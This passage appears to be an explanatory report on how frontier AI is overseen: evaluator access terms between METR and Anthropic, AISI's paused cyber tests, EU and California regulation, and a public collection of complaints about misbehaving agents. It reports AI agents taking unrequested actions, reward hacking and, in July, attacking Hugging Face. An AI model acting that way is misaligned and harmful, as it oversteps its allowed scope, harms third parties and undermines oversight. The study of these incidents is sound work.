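METR has worked with Anthropic under at least three sets of terms. For Mythos 5.2, METR had access to the model and some company information, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms for METR's investigation of the four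 cybersecurity incidents are much broader. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

A system card could describe any of these as "independently evaluated." Jurkovic and colleagues could find faults in Anthropic's argument by reviewing it, but they could not find an incident that the report left out. The investigators with access to transcripts might find such an incident, and the January case was found during preparations for their investigation.

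Evaluators can also cause harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident with Mythos 5. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1, with monitoring of tests as they run and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits are reasonable, but they also make the tests less realistic.

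Reports from users cover real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents and rates 121 of them as severe. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified the events. The complaints can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many uses they came from. They are more useful for suggesting what to test next. Unrequested actions by overeager agents account for 43% of the reports and would be a sensible place to start.

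Governments can compel access that an evaluator has to negotiate. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the incidents happened, The Next Web reported in October.

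California relies more on what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report argues that California needs a stronger system of evaluators to do the verifying and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

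The first big test of SB 53, California's first AI safety law, came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A regulator that learns of such an attack from the news can still compare it with the company's system card, but the regulator depends on the company or the victim to make the attack public.
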